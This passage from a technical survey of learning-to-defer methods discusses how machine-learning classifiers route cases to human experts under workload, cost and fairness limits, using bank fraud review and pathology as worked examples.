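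Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, look for the best possible pair of classifier and triage policy instead of a good approximation. They restrict both to linear rules, which split the cases with a flat boundary. Without deferral, if some linear classifier makes no errors on the training data, an algorithm can find one quickly. With deferral, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate appreciably below one-half, even when a perfect pair exists.

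The proof uses an expert who answers "no" to everything. The system then answers "yes" only when the policy leaves a case to the classifier and the classifier answers "yes". Finding the right policy and classifier therefore means finding two flat boundaries that together enclose all the "yes" cases, a problem that computer scientists already knew was hard.

Hardness in general does not rule out solving moderate instances, so Mozannar and colleagues write the task as a mixed-integer linear programme, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. For each training case $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the policy defers it and $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong. A third variable, $\phi_i$, must be at least $t_i - r_i$ and at least zero, so it counts the classifier's error only when the classifier keeps the case. The programme minimises

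$$\sum_i \big(\phi_i + r_i\,\mathbf{1}[h_i \neq y_i]\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \le b$$

along with constraints that tie $r_i$ and $t_i$ to the two linear rules. The workload limit takes a single line, and the solver satisfies it exactly on the training data. A developer could add a limit for each type of case in the same way.

The programme can take a long time to solve because it has two yes-or-no variables per training case, or 2,000 for a sample of 1,000 applications and two million for the public fraud data set. Its advantage shows on small problems. In one simulation with 1,000 training cases, where the best achievable error was 7.5 per cent, the exact method reached 11.2 per cent on new cases and the best earlier method 21.4 per cent. The exact method stayed above 7.5 per cent because its solution is exact only for the training data. Likewise, the workload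 limit is certain to hold only on the training data. When Mozannar and colleagues compare methods at different levels of coverage, they move a threshold after training instead of using the constraint.

### Putting a price on deferral

A softer approach leaves the number of deferrals free and charges for each one. Mozannar and Sontag made this practical for neural networks by treating "defer" as one more answer. A fraud model then has three outputs instead of two: fraud, legitimate and defer. If $q$ denotes the probabilities the network assigns to its outputs, their surrogate loss for a case with correct answer $y$ and expert decision $h$ is

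$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[h = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term trains the network to give the correct answer. The second term, which applies only when the expert is right, also rewards the network for deferring. Suppose that applications of some type are fraudulent 70 per cent of the time and that analysts judge 80 per cent of them correctly. The loss is lowest when the outputs are in the proportions 0.7 for fraud, 0.3 for legitimate and 0.8 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, and it is the right choice because the analysts are right more often than the best automatic answer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it always leads to the right choice if the network can represent any function.

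The developer adds a penalty $c$ to the expert's loss to discourage deferral. The best policy then defers a case only if its error gap exceeds $c$, so the penalty has the same effect as the shadow price. Penalties can also make the classifier underfit, which is one reason some researchers prefer to apply them after training.

The loss has another weakness for anyone who wants the model to specialise. Suppose that an application is fraudulent, the analyst says so, and the network puts 90 per cent of its weight on deferral and 5 per cent on each answer. The system gets the case right, yet the loss is about 3.1, far above its minimum of about 1.4, because the first term still penalises the network for failing to recognise the fraud itself. Mozannar and colleagues propose an alternative:

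$$-2\log\big(q_y + \mathbf{1}[h=y]\,q_{\text{defer}}\big)$$

On the same application this loss is only about 0.1. When the expert is right, the network can either learn the answer or defer, and the loss penalises neither choice. If a perfect pair of model and policy exists within the chosen type of network, minimising this loss finds it. Mozannar and Sontag's loss does not guarantee this, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that extensions of their loss to several experts also lack the guarantee.

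Mozannar and colleagues compared the new loss with several older methods. The loss included a tuned weight that also encourages the classifier to fit deferred cases. The table below gives the percentage of decisions that the whole system got right. "Trained separately" means the classifier learned without regard to the expert, and a second model then estimated when the expert would do better.

| Data | New joint loss | Trained separately | Okati and colleagues' method |
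|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data that two linear rules fit perfectly | 97.9 | 91.8 | 87.0 |
| Photographs, with a synthetic expert perfect on half the classes | 79.5 | 62.1 | 74.9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 96.9 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
| Offensive language in tweets | 92.4 | 92.1 | 90.6 |
| Heavily blurred or distorted photographs | 75.5 | 74.3 | 65.5 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.5 | 89.4 |

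In the first two rows, which use simulated experts, joint training does better by 6 and 17 percentage points. The other rows use decisions by real people. Across all nine such tasks in the comparison, the joint loss ranged from 0.7 points worse than separate training to 1.2 points better. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the separate method first. They also caution that their test was unfavourable to Okati and colleagues' algorithm, because it gave the algorithm single expert decisions instead of probabilities.

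None of these systems had a workload limit, so the figures do not show how much a limit in training would help a busy team. They do suggest that simulated experts, with their sharply defined strengths, exaggerate the benefit of specialising. The real experts' mistakes may overlap more with the model's. Several of the models also started from networks already trained on other data, so they have less to gain from leaving part of the task to experts.

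### Charging each expert separately

With several experts, the developer can set a different charge for each. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, first train a predictor in the ordinary way and then train a deferral function that assigns each case to the most suitable expert. A common choice of cost in this approach, as Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, set it out, is

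$$c_k(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[g_k(x) \neq y] + \beta_k$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the decision of expert $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the charge for asking that expert. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a slightly more general cost for a single expert, which also puts an adjustable weight on the expert's errors. In much of this work the experts are larger and smaller machine models, and the charge stands for computing expense. The formula applies equally to analysts.

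With the right values, these charges reproduce Wu and colleagues' optimal assignment. But because the predictor is already fixed, the charges affect only who receives each case. The two-stage method therefore loses the specialisation described in Proposition 4, but it doesn't require retraining the predictor whenever a charge changes.

### Why a price does not cap a busy day

A deferral penalty matches a budget only while it equals the budget's threshold. Okati and colleagues write this threshold as $t_{P,b,m}$ because it depends on the distribution of cases $P$, the budget $b$, and the model $m$. When the mix of cases changes, the matching penalty changes too.

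Suppose the bank sets a penalty of 0.03 for each deferral. About 5 per cent of routine applications have an error gap above 0.03, compared with 55 per cent of unusual ones, such as those from people with no credit history. On an ordinary day the bank receives 900 routine and 100 unusual applications. It defers 45 routine and 55 unusual ones, which fills its 100 places. If 780 routine and 220 unusual applications arrive the next day, the bank defers 39 and 121 at the same penalty, or 160 in all. The penalty would have to rise until only the 100 largest gaps exceeded it.

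The threshold can also defer too few applications. On a day with 976 routine applications and 24 unusual ones, it defers about 62, which leaves the analysts with 38 free places. An application with a gap of 0.02 still stays with the model, even though the analysts have room to review it and doing so would reduce expected errors. A change in volume can also cause a mismatch, even if the mix is stable. With the usual mix, 1,600 applications produce 160 deferrals, but the analysts can review only 100.

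A budget imposed during training has much the same weakness once training ends. Okati and colleagues' second network uses only an application's features, not the number of applications it has already deferred. If it learned to defer 5 per cent of routine applications and 55 per cent of unusual ones, it will also send the analysts 160 cases on the busy day. The budget held for the mix of cases in the training data, but in use the policy behaves like one with a fixed price.

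Setting a price per review is sometimes appropriate. If the bank pays an outside firm a fee for each review and the firm can take any number, then reviewing 160 applications on a busy day is correct, because each review is worth more than its fee. A price causes problems when a developer uses it to represent a team of fixed size, because it does not cap the number of reviews.

Even with a stable mix, finding the right penalty weight can be difficult. Nguyen and colleagues tried to control coverage by penalising the network for missing a target, with a weight setting the penalty's strength. On CIFAR-100, a data set of small photographs, their target was for the model to decide 20 per cent of cases. With a weight of 1 the model decided none, and with a weight of 50 it decided all of them. They repeatedly narrowed the range between those weights but did not find one that worked.

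Nguyen and colleagues also make a weaker objection, to a separate charge for each expert. They argue that colleagues usually earn similar salaries, so nobody could say what the charges should be. But the charges that balance a team are shadow prices, which can differ greatly between two radiologists on the same salary. They need a reliable way to find these charges, and their own method supplies one.

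### Workload bounds inside expectation-maximisation

Nguyen and colleagues build on expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some of the data are hidden. The method alternates between an E step, which uses the current model to estimate the hidden data, and an M step, which uses those estimates to improve the model. Here, what is hidden is which decision-maker should handle each training case. If some experts did not label every case, their missing labels are hidden too.

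The system consists of an AI classifier and a gating model, which looks at a case and gives a probability of choosing each expert or the classifier. Training runs through the following steps on each batch of cases:

1. A separate network for each expert predicts the labels that expert did not supply.
2. For each case, the E step multiplies the gating model's probability for each decision-maker by how well that decision-maker's answer fits the correct one. After rescaling, the results form a set of probabilities $q_i$ for who should handle case $i$.
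3. A further step changes these probabilities as little as possible so that each decision-maker's average share falls within its workload bounds.
4. The M step trains the gating model to reproduce the adjusted probabilities, and trains the networks that represent the experts and the classifier on the labels.

The third step is the new one. If $\varepsilon_l$ and $\varepsilon_u$ hold the lower and upper bounds for each decision-maker, it solves

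$$\min_{\tilde q}\ \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde q_i \,\|\, q_i\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \varepsilon_l \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \tilde q_i \le \varepsilon_u$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adjusted probabilities are from the originals. The solution has a simple form:

$$\tilde q_i(k) \;\propto\; q_i(k)\, e^{-(\lambda_{u,k} - \lambda_{l,k})}$$

The algorithm multiplies every probability for expert $k$ by the same factor, then rescales the probabilities for each case to add up to one. The multiplier $\lambda_{u,k}$ is positive only if expert $k$ would otherwise exceed the upper bound, and $\lambda_{l,k}$ is positive only if the expert would otherwise fall short of the lower bound. These play the same role as the earlier multipliers, but the algorithm recalculates them for every batch.

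In a batch of four cases with one radiologist and one classifier, the E step might give the radiologist probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Her average share would be 0.7, above her upper bound of 0.5. Multiplying her odds on every case by about three-eighths lowers the probabilities to 0.77, 0.60, 0.36 and 0.27, which average 0.5. The order of the cases doesn't change, so she is still most likely to receive the ones that suit her best.

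Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 with two synthetic experts and on three sets of medical or biological images with human labels. They trained at a range of coverage levels and calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. On images of colon tissue from Chaoyang hospital in China, labelled by two pathologists, the method scored 90.0 with half the labels missing, and the best alternative scored 88.1. However, this advantage comes from the way the method fills in missing labels, since the strongest alternatives used the same workload constraint and all the methods became identical when no labels were missing.

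A separate experiment on the Chaoyang images shows the effect of the bounds. Three pathologists, with accuracies of 91, 87 and 99 per cent, shared the work with a classifier that was 82 per cent accurate. The classifier was to decide a quarter of the 2,139 test images. One version of the training left open how the rest were divided among the pathologists, and the other required equal shares.

| | No control over individual shares | Equal shares required |
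|---|---|---|
| Pathologist with 91% accuracy | 16.5% of images | 26.5% |
| Pathologist with 87% accuracy | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| Pathologist with 99% accuracy | 46.3% | 26.4% |
| Classifier | 25.1% | 24.1% |
| Accuracy of the whole system | 97.42% | 96.35% |

Without workload control, the best pathologist received almost half of all images. Equal shares cut her workload by two-fifths but lowered accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, or about 23 more errors on the test set. Nguyen and colleagues recommend an even division because they consider this loss small and an overworked expert may become less accurate. They did not measure whether accuracy fell as workload rose, and 23 more errors in reading tissue samples could matter a great deal. The 99 per cent figure is also inflated, because the correct answer was the majority vote of the same three pathologists.

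Equal shares improved accuracy on MiceBone, a set of microscope images with eight annotators. The annotator with the highest accuracy on the training images, 86.59 per cent, scored 84.45 per cent on the test images, while another went from 86.54 to 87.56 per cent. Spreading the cases helped because a system that sends most of them to whoever did best in training will sometimes pick the wrong person.

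The bounds apply to averages over the training batches, and the gating model only learns to imitate the adjusted probabilities, so the actual shares can miss their targets. In the table, two pathologists with a target of 25 per cent received more than 26. With the first two pathologists and a classifier with a target of half the images, the classifier took 54.7 per cent and the weaker pathologist received 20.4 per cent instead of 25. Deviations of this size would not matter to a planner who works with monthly averages. But at a clinic with 1,000 cases a day and pathologists who can read 250 each, an extra 1.5 percentage points gives a pathologist 15 cases a day that they have no time to read, even if the mix of cases stays the same.

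Batch size also matters because the method enforces the bounds within each batch. In a batch of 20, few images may suit a particular pathologist, but she must still receive her share. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the batch size from 20 to 100 with 30 per cent of the labels missing, the area under the Chaoyang curve rose from 87.6 to 90.5.

The bounds are also fixed when training starts. The method needs a network for each expert, and one run with the eight MiceBone annotators took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4.4 hours for the simplest alternative. Training separate systems for five staffing levels would take about 64 hours. A hospital that plans its rota months ahead has time for this, but retraining is too slow when someone calls in sick that morning.

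### When the loss itself favours a few experts

The shares in the Chaoyang experiment were unequal because one pathologist was much better than the others. Two papers from 2026 show that training can also favour some experts for reasons unrelated to their skill.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) examines losses that extend Mozannar and Sontag's idea by adding one "defer" output for each expert. The simplest version rewards the network once for the correct answer and once for every expert who was right. If six of eight experts judged a case correctly, that case has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so the network learns most from examples where it makes little difference who decides.

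PiCCE, a method Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, removes this effect by rewarding only the correct expert with the highest current score in each case. But all the outputs share a total probability of one, so raising one lowers the rest. Suppose two analysts are equally good at spotting forged documents, and the first starts with a slightly higher score by chance. Each time both are right, training raises the first analyst's score and lowers the second's, so the gap widens even though the second has made no mistakes. Montreuil and colleagues call this starvation, and find that it can suppress specialists who are rarely needed.

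With unlimited capacity, giving one of two identical analysts too low a score would do little harm, since the other could take every forged document. But when the higher-scored analyst has no capacity left, the bank needs to know who is next best, and the scores rank the other analyst too low.

Montreuil and colleagues propose splitting the network's output into two parts. One gives probabilities for the possible answers, which add up to one. The other independently estimates each expert's probability of being right, so one expert's success no longer lowers another's score. In their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10H and Covertype, a data set about forest types, this was the only method that both stayed stable as the number of experts grew and improved on the classifier alone every time.

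Cortes and colleagues study a related problem in the two-stage setting, where one expert is the best choice for most cases and the deferral function learns to pass over the others. They set a separate margin for each expert, which determines how steeply the loss rises when the function scores another expert higher. Experts who are seldom the best choice get a smaller margin, so wrongly passing over one of them raises the loss more. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs, an earlier method sent 0.04 per cent of cases to the least-used of three simulated experts. The new method sent 10 per cent, and the error rate fell from 34.9 to 33.7 per cent.

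Using experts better can mean using them less equally. When Cortes and colleagues used trained models as the experts on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, their method raised the busiest expert's share from 52 to 77 per cent while reducing the error rate from 7.5 to 5.8 per cent. A model can handle the extra cases, but an analyst who already had a full day's work could not, and neither this loss nor Montreuil and colleagues' limits how many cases she is sent.

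## Setting the limit after training

Post-hoc methods train the model once and then change only the triage rule, so a bank that loses two analysts overnight can adjust the rule by morning. They are also the only option for a bank that buys its model and cannot alter it. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) add in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that retraining a large pretrained model can be too expensive to be practical.

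### How a deferral charge can spoil the model

Another reason to keep the limit out of training is that penalizing deferral during training can make the model itself worse, as Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with a larger network as the expert. They used a version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss with a fixed penalty $c$ for each deferral. As the penalty rose, the small network underfit, becoming less accurate even on its own training images.

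The reason lies in how the charge enters the loss. With $L$ possible answers, the loss for one case is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; c\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log q_k \;-\; \mathbf{1}[h=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The middle term disappears when the deferral charge is zero. Otherwise it rewards the network for putting some weight on every answer. Suppose the correct answer is certain and the expert gets it wrong. The loss is then lowest when the correct answer has probability $(1+c)/(1+Lc)$ and each wrong answer has $c/(1+Lc)$. With a charge of 0.1, these probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08 for two possible answers, and 0.10 and 0.009 for 100. The correct answer still has the highest probability, so the loss remains consistent, but a network trained on limited data can easily confuse answers whose target probabilities are so close.

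A fraud model has only two answers, so this problem should barely affect it. Narasimhan and colleagues saw a smaller drop on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They also note that Mozannar and Sontag's original loss differs slightly and smooths only the cases the expert gets wrong.

Underfitting also does not prove that the limit must wait until after training. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier loss that removes the unwanted term while still training everything in one stage. However, Liu and colleagues found that underfitting returns when there are several experts, even if deferring carries no penalty. The network has to divide its probability among the answers and all the experts, so each answer's target shrinks as the team grows. If eight analysts are each right 90 per cent of the time, probabilities of 0.70 for fraud and 0.30 for legitimate become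 targets of about 0.085 and 0.037. The problem does not depend on having many possible answers, so it could affect a bank. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Liu and colleagues added simulated experts on different groups of dog breeds. Each new expert made the team more capable, yet the whole system's accuracy fell.

### Two ways to add the charge later

Narasimhan and colleagues train the network with free deferral and bring in the charge afterwards. Their first method needs two estimates for each case: $\pi_y(x)$, the probability of each answer, and $\epsilon(x)$, the expert's chance of error. The system defers when

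$$\big(1 - \max_y \pi_y(x)\big) - \epsilon(x) \;\ge\; c$$

The left side is the estimated error gap. Since $c$ appears only in this comparison, the bank can adjust $c$ at any time without changing the network.

Getting both estimates from one existing loss is hard. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) showed that Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives unreliable estimates of the expert's error rate. Their alternative uses a separate yes-or-no prediction for each answer and for the expert. This improves the estimate for the expert but can make the answer probabilities worse when there are many classes. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore use ordinary training for the answers and a yes-or-no prediction for the expert.

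They prove that the extra loss over the best possible rule is at most $1+c$ times the average total error in the answer probabilities, plus twice the average error in $\epsilon$. This guarantee is loose. If the fraud probabilities are off by three percentage points and the analysts' error rates by five, it allows an extra loss of about 0.16, whereas the bank's entire loss in the first example was 0.022.

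The second method freezes the part of the network that produces answers and trains only the deferral output. This output learns whether the model's expected error is larger than the expert's error plus the charge. This is simpler than estimating both probabilities accurately, but each new charge requires another short round of training.

The experiments used simulated experts rather than people. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, these were networks trained on only some of the classes. Both methods beat the joint losses at most rates of deferral. The advantage was clearest when few cases went to the expert, as they would in a team with little capacity. At these low rates, the joint losses did worse than a conventionally trained small network that never deferred. Adjusting the threshold worked slightly better than retraining the deferral output, except in a synthetic test where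 the model was too simple to estimate the answer probabilities well.

### Turning a budget into a threshold

A bank usually knows how many cases its analysts can take, not what to charge for each. It can turn a budget directly into a threshold:

1. Use past applications to train estimates of the model's and the analysts' chances of error.
2. Calculate the estimated gap for 10,000 recent applications that played no part in training, known as held-out data.
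3. Sort these gaps. For a budget of $b = 0.10$, set the threshold at the 1,000th largest, which is the $(1-b)$ quantile. If that gap is negative, use zero.
4. Defer each new application whose estimated gap is above the threshold.
5. If capacity falls to 60 reviews a day, return to the sorted list and use the 600th-largest gap.

The last step takes seconds. Steps 2 and 3 don't require correct answers, so the bank can use last week's applications before it knows which were fraudulent. Soen and colleagues point out that finding the matching charge through training could, at worst, require training a new rule for every value the bank tries.

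Step 1 estimates the gap, whereas Okati and colleagues' second network learns only from "defer" or "keep" marks. Charusaie and Samadi prove that such marks can discard information the rule needs. For example, two banks might each have a type of application where the model is right two-thirds of the time and the analysts are right whenever the model is wrong. Both banks mark the cases the model gets wrong "defer" and the rest "keep". At the first bank, the analysts are also right on the rest, so it should defer the whole type. At the second, the analysts are wrong on the rest, so it should defer none. A network trained only on the marks cannot distinguish the two banks. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) suggests a target that avoids this problem: 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. The target's average is the error gap,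 which is one-third at the first bank and minus one-third at the second.

The held-out data must be separate because a model tends to be more confident about cases it was trained on. *SelectiveNet* (2019) reports that a standard confidence method, with its threshold set on the training images, kept only 64 per cent of new images when the target was 75 per cent. A bank with the same shortfall would plan to defer 250 of 1,000 applications but send its analysts about 360. Across five targets, the average miss was 12 percentage points.

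Using held-out data removes most of this error. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 data sets. On tasks with two classes, the model kept at least the intended share of cases in only 40 to 57 per cent of trials. This is expected because an estimated quantile is about as likely to be slightly too high as too low. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the best method met the target 98 per cent of the time. But for the bank, two points is 20 applications in 1,000, or a fifth of its review capacity.

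More held-out cases make the estimated share more accurate. With 1,000 cases, the estimate is typically off by about one percentage point, or about ten applications a day, in the same direction every day until someone recalculates the threshold. With 10,000, it is off by about three applications a day. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) also points to corrected thresholds that guarantee the required coverage with high probability but defer somewhat fewer cases.

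### From an average to a cap

Even a perfectly placed threshold controls only the average number of deferrals. With 1,000 independent applications a day and a budget of 10 per cent, the daily number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$, or about 9.5. The bank can leave a margin by aiming for an average below 100.

| Average number deferred | Days with more than 100 | Average excess per day |
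|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 3.8 |
| 95 | 27% | 1.7 |
| 90 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 85 | 4% | 0.2 |
| 82 | 2% | less than 0.1 |

Aiming for 82 almost eliminates breaches, but leaves about 18 places empty on an average day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 101st application. Suppose the model decides any applications the analysts cannot reach, the deferred applications have an average gap of 0.10, and those near the threshold have gaps of about 0.03. Compared with choosing the best 100 every day, aiming for 100 then adds about 0.4 errors a day, aiming for 95 adds about 0.3, and aiming for 82 adds more than 0.5. Aiming for 82 therefore makes sense only if breaches do harm beyond these errors, for instance by forcing people to work late or delaying urgent cases.

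Real applications also arrive in clusters. A marketing campaign can bring in many unusual customers at once, and an organised gang may submit dozens of similar forms. If the expected share of deferrals varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two percentage points, deferrals would still exceed the cap on about one day in five with a target of 82.

If the bank can wait, it can rank the whole day's applications and take the top 100, so it doesn't need a margin. According to Narasimhan and colleagues, Verma and Nalisnick proposed this kind of ranking for a hard limit on expert work. Ranking also adapts immediately to an unusual mix of cases. But the first applicant of the morning must wait until evening for an answer, and the analysts cannot start until the model has scored every application.

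As a compromise, the bank could use smaller batches, ranking 100 applications every hour for ten hours and deferring the ten with the largest gaps each time. No application would wait more than an hour for triage, and the bank would still defer exactly 100 a day. On average, about 11 of the applications with the day's 100 largest gaps would not be deferred because too many arrived in the same hour. Most of those would be close to the cut-off, so the loss would be small unless difficult applications tended to arrive together.

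### Adding fairness and other limits

A single threshold can affect some kinds of case much more than others. In the 2024 benchmark, when models kept 70 per cent of cases, the rarer class's share of the kept cases was less than half its normal level for 11 of the 18 methods. A bank may be glad to have frauds sent to its analysts in this way, but it would be less happy if applicants from one ethnic group had to wait for a human decision far more often than others, or if approval rates differed between groups.

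Making the model and the analysts fair separately does not solve this. Suppose the model and the analysts would each approve half the applicants in each of two groups. The final approval rates will still differ if the policy happens to defer the people analysts would approve in the first group and the people they would refuse in the second. Charusaie and Samadi therefore apply the constraints to the final decision, whether the model or an analyst makes it.

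Their method extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. The lemma finds the test most likely to detect a real effect while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The answer is to divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by its probability under the other, and set a threshold on the ratio. Charusaie and Samadi allow any number of options and several limits. For a deferral system, the options are the possible answers plus deferral, and the best rule chooses the option $j$ with the highest value of

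$$\psi_{0,j}(x) - \sum_i k_i\,\psi_{i,j}(x)$$

$\psi_{0,j}$ is the chance that option $j$ leads to a correct decision, $\psi_{i,j}$ is how much that option adds to the quantity that limit $i$ restricts, and $k_i$ is the limit's shadow price. For a deferral budget, $\psi_{i,j}$ is 1 for deferral and 0 for every answer, so $k_i$ is the shadow price of a review. Other terms can represent equal approval rates, a maximum rate of missed frauds, or a requirement to defer cases unlike the training data.

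Consider an application with a 58 per cent chance of being legitimate. Analysts would judge it correctly 65 per cent of the time and approve it half the time, and each review carries a penalty of 0.05. Without a fairness limit, approval scores 0.58, refusal 0.42 and deferral 0.60, so the application goes to an analyst. Suppose equal approval rates require a penalty of 0.08 for each approval in one group and a bonus of 0.08 in the other. Deferral scores change by half as much as approval scores, because analysts approve half the time. In the first group, approval falls to 0.50 and deferral to 0.56, so the application still goes to an analyst. In the second group, approval rises to 0.66 and deferral to 0.64, so the model approves it.

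With one limit, the penalty that enforces it is easy to find, because the constrained quantity moves in only one direction as the penalty increases. Charusaie and Samadi search over combinations of penalties when there are several limits. Their guarantees for new data cover only a single limit, so a bank that wanted both a budget and a fairness rule would have to rely on its own tests.

The first of Charusaie and Samadi's two experiments predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend, using COMPAS, a set of records on 7,214 defendants. For 1,000 of them, people had read a description and made their own prediction. Charusaie and Samadi's method reached smaller differences between white and non-white defendants in the rate of positive predictions than two earlier methods could. It was not necessarily more accurate when larger differences were acceptable.

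The second experiment used ACSIncome, an income-prediction task based on 1.6 million survey records. A synthetic expert was correct for 85 per cent of white people and 60 per cent of non-white people. This time, the experiment limited the difference in error rates between the groups. On new data, the difference stayed close to each limit tested, and accuracy rose as the limit became looser. Neither experiment imposed a deferral budget, so the method's ability to enforce one alongside fairness remains a theoretical result.

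### Deferral without training a triage policy

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, go further and train no triage policy. They use conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers. The user picks an error rate $\alpha$, and the set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The model decides when the set has one answer and defers to a person when it has more.

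To pick that person, the system compares the experts' records on similar choices. If the set for a photograph of a skin lesion contains melanoma and a harmless mole, the system considers only past cases in which both the correct answer and the expert's answer were one of those two. It sends the photograph to the expert who was most accurate on those cases. A new expert can join after labelling a small test set, and removing an expert requires no new training.

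Bary and colleagues compared this with trained methods, using three networks as the model. The table gives the range of results across the networks and the result for the strongest trained method that also started from a pretrained model.

| | Accuracy | Share deferred | Labels per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-H, conformal | 99.2–99.5% | 49–64% | 1,500 |
| CIFAR10-H, trained | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 |
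| Skin lesions, conformal | 89.6–90.8% | 32–39% | 840 |
| Skin lesions, trained | 89.2–90.2% | 7–15% | 8,000 |

The method needed far fewer labels than the trained system and matched its accuracy on skin lesions, where the experts were synthetic. But it sent two to five times as many of those images to the experts. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the trained system's extra training, which also improved its classifier. For a clinic whose doctors can read a tenth of its images, the trained system would be much closer to the limit.

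The rate $\alpha$ affects workload only indirectly. Raising it usually makes the sets smaller, so more of them contain a single answer and fewer cases go to people. With one common way of building the sets, though, a high $\alpha$ leaves many of them empty, and the workload rises again because the system defers those cases too. Bary and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for accuracy, not to meet a budget. A clinic could instead try different values on held-out data until the right share was deferred, but it would still control only the average share deferred. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases the model accepts and another to set the size of the answer sets, so the share accepted no longer depends on a single setting.

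The method loses most of its advantage in fraud detection. With two possible answers, every ambiguous set contains both, so an analyst's record on that set is her overall accuracy. Every ambiguous application would go to the most accurate analyst, however many she already had. The rule also doesn't account for whether she is likely to do better than the model.

### When the estimated gaps are wrong

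Some errors in the estimates do no harm. If every estimated gap is too high by 0.05, the order of the cases stays the same and the quantile also rises by 0.05, so the bank defers the same applications unless the zero limit applies. With a fixed threshold, the same error would push many more cases over it.

Errors that differ between types of case are more serious. If the model is overconfident about applicants with no credit history, their estimated gaps will be too small and their cases will stay with the model. The number of deferrals will still look right, so the bank will discover the problem only when it learns the correct answers for cases that no analyst reviewed.

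Soen and colleagues show how much the choice of estimate can matter. Their method trains a scorer to distinguish two weighted versions of the data, one favouring cases the model gets right and the other those the expert gets right. Cases more typical of the expert's version go to the expert. They compared it with four alternatives on photographs and medical images, again using networks as experts. All the methods performed similarly on clean data. When the expert was a specialist, ranking by the model's confidence did very badly on a set of skin images. Estimating the difference in accuracy directly did well there but failed on a set of tissue images. The new method came first or second in most of the difficult settings. One scorer worked across the full range of deferral rates, although the method's theoretical guarantees apply to only one threshold at a time.

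All of these methods are limited by the information available about the expert. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* notes that if the expert's performance is hard to predict from that information, a post-hoc rule may defer by the model's confidence alone. A bank with few records of its analysts' decisions could therefore pay for a more complicated system that does no more than rejection learning.

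Changes in the data can affect both the threshold and the ranking of cases. If the mix of applications shifts, the bank can detect the effect by counting deferrals and can recalculate the quantile from recent cases. Wu and colleagues automate this correction with a running tally that keeps each agent close to its long-run share. If fraudsters change their methods, the ranking may become wrong, and a new threshold will correct the number of deferrals but not the choice of cases.

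### A model that never specialised

Leaving the model unchanged also gives up the benefit of training it on the cases it will keep. In a test reported in their paper's supplementary material, Narasimhan and colleagues trained one model in the ordinary way, with no knowledge of the expert, and added a deferral rule afterwards. For most deferral charges, this model did worse than the models trained with no charge for deferring. Their best post-hoc systems had therefore already learned something about the expert before anyone set a charge.

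This suggests that the bank can train its model with the analysts' past decisions, without fixing how many cases they will take, and then set the threshold each morning. Narasimhan and colleagues did not test that arrangement with a hard budget. They suggest alternately updating the model and the penalty for deferral, but this would bring the limit back into training and again fit the model to one level of staffing.

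## Sharing cases across a team, with fraud detection as the test

A threshold on the error gap can pick the 100 applications that most need a human decision, but it treats the bank's analysts as interchangeable. Analysts are good at different things, and each can handle only a limited number of cases a day. Alves and colleagues therefore argue that a bank should decide who handles each case for a whole batch at once. Their system, DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework"), leaves capacity out of training and accounts for it only when assigning the day's cases. The group tested DeCCaF on simulated fraud alerts, and most of its members work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

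### Why a greedy rule wastes good analysts

Suppose two applications are waiting, and two analysts have time for one each. The table gives each analyst's chance of judging each application correctly.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| First application | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Second application | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A greedy rule takes the applications in order and gives each one to the best analyst who is still free. It sends the first to A and leaves B to guess at the second, so the expected number of correct decisions is 1.45. Swapping the analysts raises this number to 1.80, losing 0.05 on the first application and gaining 0.40 on the second. If the second application had arrived first, the greedy rule would have happened to produce the better arrangement.

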